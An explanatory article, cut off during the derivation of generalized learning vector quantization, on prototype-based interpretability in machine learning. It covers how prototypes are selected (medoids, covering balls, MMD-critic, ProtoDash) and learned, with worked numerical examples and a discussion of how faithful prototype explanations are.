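# Prototype-based interpretability in machine learning: how prototypes are found, how they explain predictions, and what the explanations are worth

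## What is a prototype explanation?

Prototype-based interpretability is a family of machine learning methods in which a model classifies new cases by comparing them with a small set of representative cases, called prototypes. The same comparisons serve as the explanation of its answer. The best-known example is ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). To explain why it classified a photograph as a red-bellied woodpecker, the program marks the bird's head and shows beside it a similar head from a training photograph of that species, with a similarity score of 6.499. It does the same for the wing, with a score of 4.392. The program weights these scores and adds them up to get a total for the species. It calculates a total for every other species in the same way and chooses the species with the highest total.

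The scores have no natural unit, so a reader can interpret one only by comparing it with others from the same network. For instance, on a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954, while the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

Prototype explanations can also be used with data other than images. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) gives the example of a survival model that predicts an intermediate risk for a new patient because the patient resembles one past patient who survived only briefly and another who survived for a moderate time.

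### What counts as a prototype

A prototype is a representative case, real or computed, that a model compares new cases with. The definition has to be loose because researchers use the word for at least three different objects. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) call the word "overloaded" in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*.

A prototype can be a class mean, a real example or a learned vector. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, use class means to build a classifier that can learn a new class from a handful of examples. Their method turns each example into a list of numbers and averages the lists for each class. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, choose real examples from the training data. A learned vector is a list of numbers that starts with random values and changes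 during training, along with the rest of the model, to improve classification. Li and colleagues use learned vectors, with a training penalty that pulls each one towards a real example.

The difference matters most to the person reading the explanation. If the prototype is a real patient, a doctor can open the record. A mean may not match any real example. For instance, averaging two handwritten 7s pixel by pixel, one with a serif and one without, produces a smudge. A learned vector has no picture until a further step creates one.

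### The nearest-prototype rule

The simplest way to use prototypes is to give a new case the class of the prototype closest to it. A model that does this is a nearest-prototype classifier. If P₁ to P_L are the sets of prototypes for the L classes, and d(x, z) is the distance between a new case x and a prototype z, then Bien and Tibshirani write the rule as

ĉ(x) = arg min over l of [ min over z in P_l of d(x, z) ].

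That is, find the closest prototype within each class, then choose the class whose closest prototype is closest overall.

Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Suppose each case consists of two measurements, class A has one prototype at (2, 1), and class B has one at (6, 5). A new case arrives at (3, 3). Its squared distance to A's prototype is (3 − 2)² + (3 − 1)² = 5, and its squared distance to B's is (3 − 6)² + (3 − 5)² = 13. The case goes to class A. (Squaring leaves the order of distances unchanged and saves taking roots.)

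The boundary between the classes lies where the two squared distances are equal:

(x − 2)² + (y − 1)² = (x − 6)² + (y − 5)²

When we multiply out both sides, the x² and y² terms cancel, leaving −4x − 2y + 5 = −12x − 10y + 61. This simplifies to 8x + 8y = 56, or x + y = 7. A case belongs to A if its measurements sum to less than 7 and to B if they sum to more. The new case's measurements sum to 6, so it belongs to A.

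The same cancellation happens with any numbers. Snell and colleagues point out that with squared distance and one prototype per class, the classifier is always equivalent to a linear one, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. So "closer to (2, 1) than to (6, 5)" and "the measurements sum to less than 7" describe the same computation. With two measurements, the second description is arguably easier to follow. For a photograph with thousands of pixels, most readers would get nothing from a list of weights but might understand a picture of the nearest prototype.

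Snell and colleagues also turn distances into probabilities. For each class, they raise e to minus the squared distance, then divide by the sum of these values so that the probabilities add up to one. For the case at (3, 3), this gives class A a probability of about 99.97%. But the probability measures only how much closer one prototype is than the other. A case at (−30, −30), far from both prototypes, has squared distances of 1,985 and 2,521, and the formula gives A an even higher probability. Because the nearest prototype can still be far away, an explanation that shows it without the distance can suggest a resemblance that does not exist.

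The example also shows that replacing an averaged prototype with a real training case can change a prediction. Suppose class A has four training cases, at (1, 2), (1, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 0). Their mean is (2, 1), the prototype used above, and no training case sits there. Anyone who wants to show a real case might substitute the closest one, (2, 2). With the mean as A's prototype, a new case at (2, 6) is assigned to B, because its squared distance is 25 to A and 17 to B. Substituting the real case reduces the squared distance to A to 16, so the model predicts A instead.

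Prototype classifiers are related to an older method, k-nearest neighbours, which keeps every training case. It classifies a new case by finding the k stored cases closest to it and choosing the most common class among them. With k = 1, it assigns the class of the nearest case. Bien and Tibshirani note that the nearest-prototype rule reduces to this when every training case is a prototype.

A classifier that keeps every training case can be misled by a single stray one. Suppose the example also has a class-B case at (3, 4), perhaps a labelling error, and all other B cases are much farther away. The one-nearest-neighbour rule now puts (3, 3) in class B, because the stray is the closest case. A vote among the three nearest neighbours restores A by two to one, and a classifier that still keeps only the prototypes at (2, 1) and (6, 5) is unaffected, because it doesn't store the stray. But if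 (3, 4) belonged to a rare but genuine variety of class B, the one-nearest-neighbour rule would pick up that variety and the two prototypes would miss it.

For interpretability, the more important difference is that a person can look through the whole set of prototypes. Past cases can also be used to explain a k-nearest neighbours prediction, but those cases could come from anywhere in the training data. One of Bien and Tibshirani's data sets has 7,291 images of handwritten digits from American ZIP codes, and the paper shows 88 prototypes for it on a single page. Someone can look through all 88 before the classifier makes any predictions and object to the odd ones.

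### Roots in psychology and computing

The word "prototype" comes from the psychology of categories. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that many everyday categories have better and worse members, whereas an old philosophical view treats a category as a definition that each thing either satisfies or fails. The instructions for one experiment gave the example of dogs, saying that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so. To find out what makes a member typical, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories such as furniture and vehicles, with a minute and a half for each thing. Each attribute was worth the number of category members that had it, and a member's score was the sum over its attributes. The scores closely matched separate ratings of typicality, with rank correlations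 between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included the blimp and the elevator, had 2. Typical members also tended to overlap less with other categories. Bien and Tibshirani build their method on much the same intuition, that a prototype should lie close to many cases of its own class and far from cases of other classes.

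The experiments do not establish that prototype classifiers reason the way people do. Rosch and Mervis said explicitly that they were describing how categories are structured, not proposing a model of how people learn them. Exemplar theory, a rival account in psychology, holds that people compare new things with many remembered instances, which sounds much more like k-nearest neighbours.

The other root is case-based reasoning, a field of artificial intelligence that grew out of Roger Schank's work on memory in the early 1980s. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, define it as solving a new problem by remembering a similar one and reusing what was learned there. Their example is a physician who is reminded of a patient from two weeks before and uses that patient's diagnosis and treatment to decide on the present ones. They count Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, a program that answered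 questions about the travels and meetings of US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, as the first such system. In each cycle, a full case-based reasoner retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution, revises the solution where it fails, and retains the result for next time. PROTOS, a later system, sorted the stored cases in each category by how prototypical they were.

Prototype classifiers use only part of case-based reasoning. They retrieve a similar case and reuse its label, but a label leaves nothing to adapt, and they do not ordinarily store the new case afterwards. Aamodt and Plaza would not call a list of measurements with a class label a typical case, because they expect a case to contain richer information and have some internal organisation. Papers that describe prototype networks as case-based reasoning use the term in this narrower sense.

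### Prototypes inside a neural network

The two-dimensional example relied on distance between raw measurements reflecting similarity, but for images it often doesn't. A handwritten 3 shifted a few pixels to the left may overlap less with the original than with somebody's 8. Modern prototype models address this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers slightly, example by example, until the network's outputs match the correct labels more often.

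Each stage of the chain turns one list of numbers into another. The intermediate lists are called latent vectors, and the space they occupy is the latent space. The digit classifier built by Li and colleagues turns an image's 784 pixel values into a latent vector of 40 numbers, then compares that vector with 15 prototypes, each also a list of 40 numbers. The geometry is the same as in the worked example, but with 40 axes instead of two. Because training shapes the space, two 3s in different handwriting can be close together in it even when their pixels differ.

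The backbone is the part of the network that produces the latent vectors. The network then computes the distances from these vectors to the prototypes, and usually a final layer weights the distances and adds them up. Li and colleagues show that the nearest-prototype rule is a special case of this design, with one prototype per class and fixed weights. Their prototypes represent whole images, while ProtoPNet's represent parts of an image, such as a head or a wing, and are called part-prototypes.

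So the similarity in a prototype explanation is similarity in the backbone's latent space. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) criticises part-prototype networks on this point, because each prototype is a latent vector and the network learns no picture of it. The image patch a reader sees is a stand-in for that vector. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes the model as combining similarities "through a transparent function", which is fair, but the transparency covers only the steps after the backbone.

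Proponents nonetheless see a large advantage over the usual post hoc approach to explaining neural networks, in which someone trains a network for accuracy and then uses a separate method to explain it. Li and colleagues object that this approach can easily produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of a single decision, none of them the real reason. A built-in explanation consists of steps the model itself takes. In ProtoPNet, the similarity scores shown to the user are the numbers the network adds up to reach its answer. Chen and colleagues contrast this with searching a trained network for whatever activates one of its units and calling that a prototype, since such a prototype plays no part in the computation.

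So the word "prototype" alone does not guarantee a built-in explanation. *OPAL* (2026), which presents its own prototype classifier, describes a separate line of work that fits prototypes to frozen classifiers, meaning networks that have finished training and no longer change. A researcher can also freeze only the backbone and train a new, readable classifier on the latent vectors it produces. The explanation is then built into the new classifier, though the backbone was not designed with it in mind. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), a study of a model for gastrointestinal images, prefers a frozen backbone because, when backbone and prototypes train together, it is impossible to separate their contributions to a good result.

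### Accuracy, faithfulness and usefulness

"Does it work?" can mean several things when the subject is a model that explains itself, and the answers need not agree.

One question is whether the model is accurate, which can be tested using only cases with known labels. Li and colleagues report 99.22% accuracy on handwritten digits for their prototype network and 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity. This is good evidence that using prototypes barely reduces accuracy on an easy task. Accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the explanations, since the ordinary network did just as well without any.

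It can also mean asking whether the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model's output actually depended on. Even a built-in explanation may not be fully faithful, because people rarely see the whole calculation. Suppose class totals are plain sums, and a display lists only the two highest similarity scores, 6 and 4, both for prototypes of class P, which totals 10. Class Q has three prototypes. If each scores 3, Q totals 9 and the model predicts P, but if each scores 3.9, Q totals 11.7 and the model predicts Q. The display is the same in both cases. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) show in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that this is a real problem, because inputs that receive different predictions can receive the same explanation, even from networks whose designers call them interpretable by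 design.

An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps the person who reads it. A complete and correct list of similarity scores may still leave a birdwatcher unsure whether two heads match because of their colour, their shape or the branch behind them. An unfaithful explanation may be clear and persuasive enough that the birdwatcher accepts a wrong answer. To measure whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give people a task and compare how well they do it with and without the explanation.

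## How are prototypes selected from a data set?

Selecting prototypes automatically requires a numerical measure of how well they represent the data, which a computer can then minimise or maximise. The main selection methods use different measures, so they can choose different prototypes from the same data. A data set of five values, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, shows most of the differences.

### Means and medoids

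The mean of the five values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 is 6, which matches none of them and is larger than four of them. The medoid is the real case with the smallest total distance to all the others. The distances from 3 to the five values are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 17, for a total of 21. The totals for 2 and 4 are both 22, and those for 1 and 20 are higher, so the medoid is 3. If the 20 were a 200, the mean would rise to 42 and the medoid would stay at 3.

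Even the medoid depends on how we measure distance. If we square each distance before adding, the medoid is 4, with a total of 270, and 3 comes second with 295. This is because squaring gives more weight to the distant value, 20.

Two standard algorithms extend these ideas to several prototypes. k-means starts with k centres, assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its cases, and repeats until nothing changes. k-medoids searches for the k real cases, called medoids, that minimise the total distance from every case to its nearest medoid. With k = 2, the best k-means centres are 2.5 and 20, and the best medoids are 20 and either 2 or 3, which tie. Raising k from 1 to 2 therefore gives the outlier its own prototype. Karolczak (2025), in slides on prototype explanations, describes finding prototypes as roughly a k-medoids problem.

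One can build a classifier by running k-means or k-medoids on each class separately. Bien and Tibshirani see two drawbacks in doing this with k-medoids. The user has to choose the number of prototypes for each class, and the algorithm ignores the other classes, so a medoid can fall in the middle of another class's cases. On simulated data with three overlapping classes, the resulting boundaries were erratic. The centres in k-means are also averages, so they come out blurred when the cases are handwritten digits. If the cases were English words, a centre would be an unreadable blend of hundreds of words.

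### Covering a class with balls

Bien and Tibshirani's own method draws a ball of radius ε around each prototype, and a prototype "covers" every case inside its ball. A good set of prototypes covers as many cases of its own class as possible, covers few cases of other classes, and is small. They write this as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers:

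minimise Σᵢ ξᵢ + Σᵢ ηᵢ + λ Σⱼ,ₗ αⱼ⁽ˡ⁾

subject to, for every training case i,

(number of own-class balls containing i) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

(number of other-class balls containing i) ≤ ηᵢ

Here αⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ is 1 if case j is a prototype for class l and 0 if it isn't. ξᵢ is 1 when no ball of the right class covers case i, and ηᵢ counts the balls of wrong classes that do. λ is the penalty for each prototype. Bien and Tibshirani usually set it to 1 divided by the number of cases, so that it only breaks ties between solutions that cover equally well.

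The problem is NP-hard, so they don't expect any fast algorithm to solve it exactly, and they offer two approximations. The relaxed version lets each α be a fraction between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an easy linear program. It then treats the fractions as probabilities, draws prototypes at random, and pools several rounds of draws. The cost of the result exceeds the best possible cost by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the class size. The greedy version starts with no prototypes. At each step it adds the candidate with the largest gain, where

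gain = own-class cases newly covered − other-class cases in the ball − λ,

and it stops when no candidate has a positive gain. Bien and Tibshirani prefer the greedy version because it needs less computation, involves no randomness and puts the prototypes in order.

Suppose the five values belong to class A, and class B has cases at 5, 6 and 7. Let ε be 1.5 and λ be 1/8. A ball around 2 contains 1, 2 and 3 and nothing from B, so its gain is 2⅞. A ball around 4 contains 3 and 4 but also 5 from B, so its gain is only ⅞. The greedy algorithm picks 2 for A (3 has the same gain) and 6 for B, whose ball contains all of B. That leaves 4 and 20 uncovered. The algorithm then adds 3, which covers 4, and 20, which covers itself, at a gain of ⅞ each. The final prototypes are 2, 3 and 20 for A and 6 for B.

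The choice of prototypes depends on both λ and ε. If we raise λ to 2, the last two additions are no longer worth making, and the algorithm stops after choosing 2 and 6. The nearest-prototype rule then puts the case at 20 in class B, because 6 is closer to it than 2 is. If we leave λ at 1/8 and widen ε to 2.5, the algorithm picks 2, 7 and 20. A single ball around 2 now covers all of A except the outlier, and 7 replaces 6 because a ball around 6 would cover A's case at 4.

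On the ZIP code digits, the method kept 7 of the 1,005 images of the digit 1, compared with 493 of 1,194 zeros and 661 of 731 twos. People write 1s in much the same way, and the first prototype, a 1, covered 986 of the 1,005 images. Every ball has the same radius, so a class with more variety needs more balls, and nobody had to set the proportion kept from each class.

The lowest test error was 2.49%, against 3.09% for a classifier that keeps all 7,291 images. Bien and Tibshirani note that 2.49% is the best of many settings scored on the same test images, so it somewhat understates the error. The set of prototypes that achieved 2.49% had 3,372 images, far more than a person could look through, and the 88 that fit on a page are only the first ones the greedy algorithm chose. After the first 458, each prototype covered only itself. A higher λ would have excluded these single-image prototypes,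 but test error kept improving as λ fell.

An older family of methods, condensation, keeps just enough cases to classify the rest correctly. In the example above, 4, 5 and 20 are enough, since the nearest-prototype rule classifies all eight cases correctly with those three. But 4 and 5 are the members of their classes that most resemble the other class, so they would illustrate those classes poorly. *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* (Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck, 2025) describes the value of cases near the boundary as a principle that all prototype methods share. But Bien and Tibshirani point out that their method keeps cases from the most uniform regions. The disagreement comes from a difference in purpose, since boundary cases are useful for shrinking a classifier and central cases for showing a person what a class looks like.

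### Matching the whole distribution

MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, selects prototypes that are spread out in the same way as the data. It measures the similarity of two cases with a kernel, a function such as

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²),

which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how fast it falls. For n cases x and m prototypes z, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

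MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The first term depends only on the data. The second lowers the discrepancy when prototypes have many cases near them, and the third raises it when prototypes are close to one another. A discrepancy of zero would mean a perfect match. At each step, the greedy algorithm adds the case that reduces the discrepancy most.

For the five values, with γ set so that the kernel is 1/2 at distance 1, it is 1/16 at distance 2, 1/512 at distance 3 and practically zero at distance 16. The best single prototype is 2 or 3, with an MMD² of 0.505. Starting from 2, adding 3 gives 0.255, because the two are near-duplicates. Adding 20 gives 0.218, and adding 4 gives 0.136, so the algorithm adds 4. The third prototype is 20, which reduces MMD² to 0.060. With two prototypes, k-medoids therefore selects the outlier and one of the other four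 values, whereas MMD-critic selects both from those four. The kernel between 20 and the other values is already practically zero, so moving the outlier to 200 would make almost no difference to MMD-critic, whereas every unit of distance adds to the k-medoids objective.

Greedy selection has a performance guarantee, but the conditions known to secure it for MMD-critic leave little to choose between prototype sets. If a score is submodular, meaning that a given prototype adds no more to a large set than to a smaller one inside it, and if the score never falls as prototypes are added, then by a 1978 theorem greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides presenting the MMD-critic paper to a journal club, gives conditions under which the method's score qualifies. One is that the similarity between any two different cases is at most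 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a case's similarity to itself. For the 7,291 ZIP code digits, that is less than three trillionths. With such a kernel, different digits have almost no similarity to each other, and all prototype sets of a given size score nearly the same. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and greedy search may still work well with ordinary kernels, though the evidence for that is experimental. On the ZIP code digits, using raw pixels, nearest-prototype classifiers built with MMD-critic had errors comparable to or lower than those built with Bien and Tibshirani's method, and the first few prototypes were especially effective.

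The "critic" in the name refers to a second step. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo argue that people over-generalise from typical examples, so a summary should also include criticisms, cases that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, MMD-critic uses the witness function,

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ),

which is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means that the prototypes neglect the region around x, and a large negative value means that they over-represent it. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, had already used this function to locate the places where a statistical model misrepresents data. In MMD-critic, the prototypes take the place of the statistical model.

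With prototypes at 2 and 4, the witness function is 0.20 at 20, 0.06 at 1 and −0.09 at 3, so 20 is the leading criticism. If we allow a third prototype, 20 becomes a prototype and 1 becomes the leading criticism, at 0.15. There is nothing unusual about 1, which is a criticism only because three equally weighted prototypes give the outlier, 20, too much weight. So it would be a mistake to read a criticism as an anomaly without checking how many prototypes there were.

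MMD-critic chooses a set of criticisms by maximising the sum of their absolute witness values plus log det K, where K is the matrix of similarities among them. For two cases with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². As the cases become identical, the determinant approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, which keeps near-duplicates out. On photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo also ran a small pilot study with people, and the results favoured showing criticisms alongside prototypes.

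### Weighted prototypes

MMD-critic counts every prototype equally, so in the example 20 stands for a third of the data when it is only a fifth. ProtoDash, from Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, gives each prototype a weight. The weights cannot be negative, because a reader would struggle to interpret a case that counts against the summary. With μⱼ as the average similarity of candidate j to the data, the method chooses a limited number of prototypes and their weights w to maximise

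Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ − ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

There are two ways to search. ProtoGreedy tries out every remaining candidate, recomputes the best weights for each trial, and keeps the candidate that raises the score most. ProtoDash saves most of this work by looking only at the slope of the score for each candidate,

μⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

At each step, ProtoDash adds the candidate with the steepest slope and then recomputes the weights once. The slope is the witness function, except that the prototypes have individual weights instead of equal ones. In effect, the next prototype is the case that the current prototypes represent least well.

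On the five values, it picks 2, then 4, then 20, as MMD-critic does, but it also assigns them weights of 0.39, 0.29 and 0.20. From the weights, a reader can see that 20 represents a real part of the data, but a smaller part than 2 does.

Adding weights makes the score no longer submodular, but Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that it is still weakly submodular for any symmetric positive definite kernel, which removes the severe condition on MMD-critic's kernel. ProtoGreedy reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best score, where γ here measures how close the score is to submodular. This bound is the familiar 63% at γ = 1 and falls to zero as γ approaches zero. ProtoDash has a somewhat lower bound, but in the experiments its results were almost indistinguishable from ProtoGreedy's.

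ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one data set to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues gradually changed a target set of handwritten digits until every image showed the same digit. As they did, ProtoDash picked more examples of that digit from an unchanged source set and gave them more weight. They also compared 40 health questionnaires from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by how well prototypes from one represented the others. They interpreted one link between questionnaires as showing that early childhood affects income, and cited a separate study in support. The method can't establish this, since it finds only that two sets of answers have similar distributions.

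*SPOT* replaces the MMD with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to move one distribution onto another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. It also produces weights, and its greedy algorithm has the 63% guarantee. Because distance counts in full, the outlier again affects which prototypes are chosen. With two prototypes for the five values and ordinary distance between points, the choice that minimizes the Wasserstein distance is 20 and either 2 or 3, as with k-medoids.

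### Pairing a prototype with its important features

The Bayesian Case Model (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) finds clusters in unlabelled data and describes each one by a prototype, which is a real case, and a list of the features that matter. The list is needed because a prototype can resemble a case in one respect and differ from it in every other. The paper gives the example of a moviegoer who shares our taste in horror films and is a good guide to them, whatever they think of cartoons.

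The model describes how the data could have been generated. For each cluster, it draws a prototype at random from the cases in the data set and flips a biased coin for each feature to decide whether that feature is important. Every possible value of a feature gets a base weight, and if the feature is important, the prototype's value gets a large bonus on top. In the paper's illustration, the base weight is 1 and the bonus is 50. A feature with three possible colours then has an expected probability of 51/53, or about 96%, of taking the prototype's colour if colour is important, and 1/3 if it isn't. Each case has its own mixture of clusters, and each of its features comes from one cluster in that mixture.

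Gibbs sampling fits the model by inferring its unknowns from the data: which cluster produced each feature, which features are important, and which case is the prototype. It starts from a guess and repeatedly redraws each unknown given the current values of all the others. A feature is important if the members of a cluster tend to share the prototype's value for it, so prototypes and important features have to be found together. The user sets the number of clusters beforehand.

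Kim, Rudin and Shah use 240 cartoon faces to compare the Bayesian Case Model with a standard topic model. One cluster consists of green, square faces whose eyes and mouths vary freely. The topic model describes this cluster with a table of probabilities for every feature, while the Bayesian Case Model describes it with one green square face and two features, colour and shape. In tests, this kind of output helped people more than the topic model's did.

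The simplicity of the explanation depends on a setting that controls how many clusters each case mixes. *Bayesian Patchworks* (2018), which presents a rival model for medical data, compares two values of this setting. At the sparser value, a single prototype explains the whole patient. At the other, one of several prototypes explains each feature. The second may fit a complicated patient better, but the doctor has to combine several partial resemblances.

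### Distance, number and rare cases

Every method above needs a measure of distance or similarity, and the choice affects both the prototypes and the accuracy. Bien and Tibshirani ran their method on six small data sets with two common distances. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between features, and city-block distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The point (3, 3) is closer to the origin than (5, 0) in straight-line distance (4.2 against 5) but farther in city-block distance (6 against 5).

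| Data set | Straight-line distance | City-block distance |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% error, 12 prototypes | 26.6% error, 5 prototypes |
| Glass | 36.6%, 34 | 47.9%, 17 |
| Heart | 21.1%, 6 | 13.3%, 4 |
| Liver | 41.7%, 16 | 32.2%, 13 |
| Vowel | 2.8%, 352 | 1.7%, 352 |
| Wine | 11.9%, 4 | 6.8%, 3 |

Neither distance is better on every data set. The test sets are small (the heart data leave about 90 cases for testing, so the gap there is about seven patients), and we can't tell from the table which distance suits which problem. But the table does show that using a default distance can noticeably lower accuracy.

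There is no general rule for how many prototypes to use. When the prototypes serve as a classifier, one can try several numbers and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out cases. ProtoDash can also stop when another prototype would improve the score by less than a set amount, and A-PETE, a method for explaining groups of decision trees, uses a similar threshold on relative improvement. A summary for human readers is more likely to be limited by how many prototypes they are willing to look at. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* leaves the number to domain expertise.

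The choice of method matters most for rare cases, which plain random sampling tends to miss. *A scalable version of MADD for big-data classification* (2026) compares a random sample of 50 cases out of 500 with a sample from a determinantal point process, a random procedure that makes similar cases unlikely to appear together. The second sample contains fewer cases from dense regions and more from sparse ones, and it reproduces the shape of the data much better. However, a reader can no longer judge from the sample how common each kind of case is.

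Preserving class proportions can also leave small classes poorly represented. Eckert and colleagues' topological method grows balls around the cases, tracks the clusters and loops that form as the radius increases, and keeps cases that belong to selected clusters or loops. On a simulated data set with classes of 400, 300 and 100 cases, it kept 42, 21 and 9. The smallest class made up an eighth of both the data and the prototypes. At that rate, a class of ten cases would get about one prototype, which would have to represent all of the variety in the class.

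The same study also found that the selected prototypes overlapped little when different parts of the data were left out, which is more worrying for anyone who reads prototypes as *the* representative cases. Eckert and colleagues ran eight selection methods on 15 real data sets, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of cases in both sets divided by the number in either. The averages ranged from 0.057 to 0.225, and their own method had the highest. Two sets of 100 prototypes with these similarities would have between 11 and 37 in common, although any two of the training sets shared most of their cases. Part of the difference may come from the settings, which they retuned each time. Many of the swaps may also be harmless, since one 7 with a serif is as good as another. The comparison did not include Bien and Tibshirani's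 method, MMD-critic or ProtoDash. Still, if a hospital's software presents one past patient as typical, it is worth checking whether slightly different records would have led it to select a very different patient.

### Explaining a separate model

Suppose two networks learn to classify the same bird photographs, one from the birds' plumage and the other from the branches behind them. MMD-critic, applied to the photographs, returns the same prototypes and criticisms for both because it takes neither network as input. The same is true of Bien and Tibshirani's method and of ProtoDash, unless someone supplies a distance measure derived from the model.

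*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, classifies Bien and Tibshirani's method and MMD-critic as techniques for explaining a trained predictor's decisions. This is accurate when the predictor is the nearest-prototype classifier built from the selected prototypes. For any other predictor, the prototypes describe its training data, but not necessarily what it learned from that data.

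That description can still be useful. Looking through a few hundred prototypes and criticisms may reveal wrong labels or a group of people missing from the data. One can also run the model on each of them. A wrong answer on a prototype suggests that the model has trouble with many similar cases, though it doesn't show why.

Researchers can make the selection depend on the model by using the model to measure the distance between cases. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo listed this as future work, and *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) did it with a kernel that rates two cases as similar when they would shift the model's parameters in similar directions. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, allow a simpler measure. Each tree sorts every case into one of its final groups, or leaves, and the distance between two cases is the share of trees that put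 them in different leaves. If two patients land in the same leaf in two trees out of three, their distance is 1/3.

Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler, who developed random forests, already used this kind of similarity to find prototypes. *RFX-Fuse* (2026) describes their procedure, which finds the case whose nearest neighbours include the most members of its own class, then takes the median of each variable over those same-class neighbours. These medians form the prototype, and the quartiles indicate how far to trust it. The prototype may not match any real patient, but unlike a single real case, it comes with a measure of spread.

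More recent work uses only real cases as prototypes. *This part looks alike this* (2025) labels each prototype with the class the model assigns to it, even if the true class is different, because the aim is to explain the model. *Alike Parts* (2026) adds a term for feature importance to the selection objective, so that a prototype and the case it explains are more likely to match on features the model relies on.

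*Alike Parts* evaluates the selected prototypes by fidelity, or how well they reproduce the model's predictions on new cases. High fidelity is good evidence that the prototypes capture what the model predicts, but weaker evidence about how it makes those predictions, because the explanation is post hoc. A forest predicts by following branches and counting votes, not by comparing the new case with prototypes.

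## How can a classifier learn its own prototypes?

Bien and Tibshirani's method and MMD-critic pick prototypes from the existing cases without changing them. A classifier can also learn its prototypes by starting with rough ones and adjusting them until it makes fewer mistakes. This often improves accuracy, but the adjusted prototypes usually no longer match any real case.

### Learning vector quantization

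Learning vector quantization (LVQ), invented by the Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen, trains a nearest-prototype classifier one case at a time. Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues (1992), in *LVQ_PAK*, the manual for their software, give the basic rule. For each training case x, find the nearest prototype w and change it as follows:

w ← w + α(x − w) if x and w belong to the same class

w ← w − α(x − w) if they belong to different classes

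All other prototypes stay where they are. The learning rate α is small and shrinks during training, and the manual recommends starting below about 0.1.

In the earlier example, class A's prototype is at (2, 1) and class B's is at (6, 5). Suppose a training case of class A is at (3, 3). The gap between it and A's prototype is (1, 2), so with α = 0.1 the prototype moves by (0.1, 0.2) to (2.1, 1.2). Its squared distance to the case falls from 5 to 4.05. The point where the class boundary crosses the diagonal also moves slightly towards B, from (3.5, 3.5) to about (3.58, 3.58). If the case had belonged to class B, A's prototype would have moved away from it, to (1.9, 0.8).

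The manual advises starting with training cases that a k-nearest neighbours vote classifies correctly. It also advises stopping after roughly 50 to 200 steps per prototype, because accuracy on new data tends to peak and then slowly decline.

Kohonen and colleagues state that LVQ is meant to define the borders between classes, not to describe how the cases in each class are distributed. Its prototypes may therefore not be typical cases. Pushing a prototype away from the other class can improve its predictions while making it less representative of its own class.

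### A cost function for prototypes

A later version, LVQ2.1, moves two prototypes at once when a case lies near the boundary between them, pulling the correct one closer and pushing the wrong one away. For the case at (3, 3), A's prototype again moves 0.22, to (2.1, 1.2), and B's moves 0.36, to (6.3, 5.2). Each step is a tenth of the distance to the case, and the wrong prototype is usually farther away, so the pushes tend to be bigger than the pulls. Over many steps, the prototypes drift away from the data. Kohonen and colleagues recommend using LVQ2.1 only briefly and with a low learning rate.

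In the mid-1990s, Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, fixed this by deriving the steps from a cost function. Let d₊ be the squared distance from a case to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d₋ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Generalized LVQ (GLVQ) uses the relative difference

μ = (d₊ − d₋) / (d₊ + d₋),

which lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier is right. For the case at (3, 3), μ = (5 − 13)/(5 + 13), or about −0.44. Training minimises the sum of f(μ) over all the cases, where f is an increasing function. Calculus then gives the steps:

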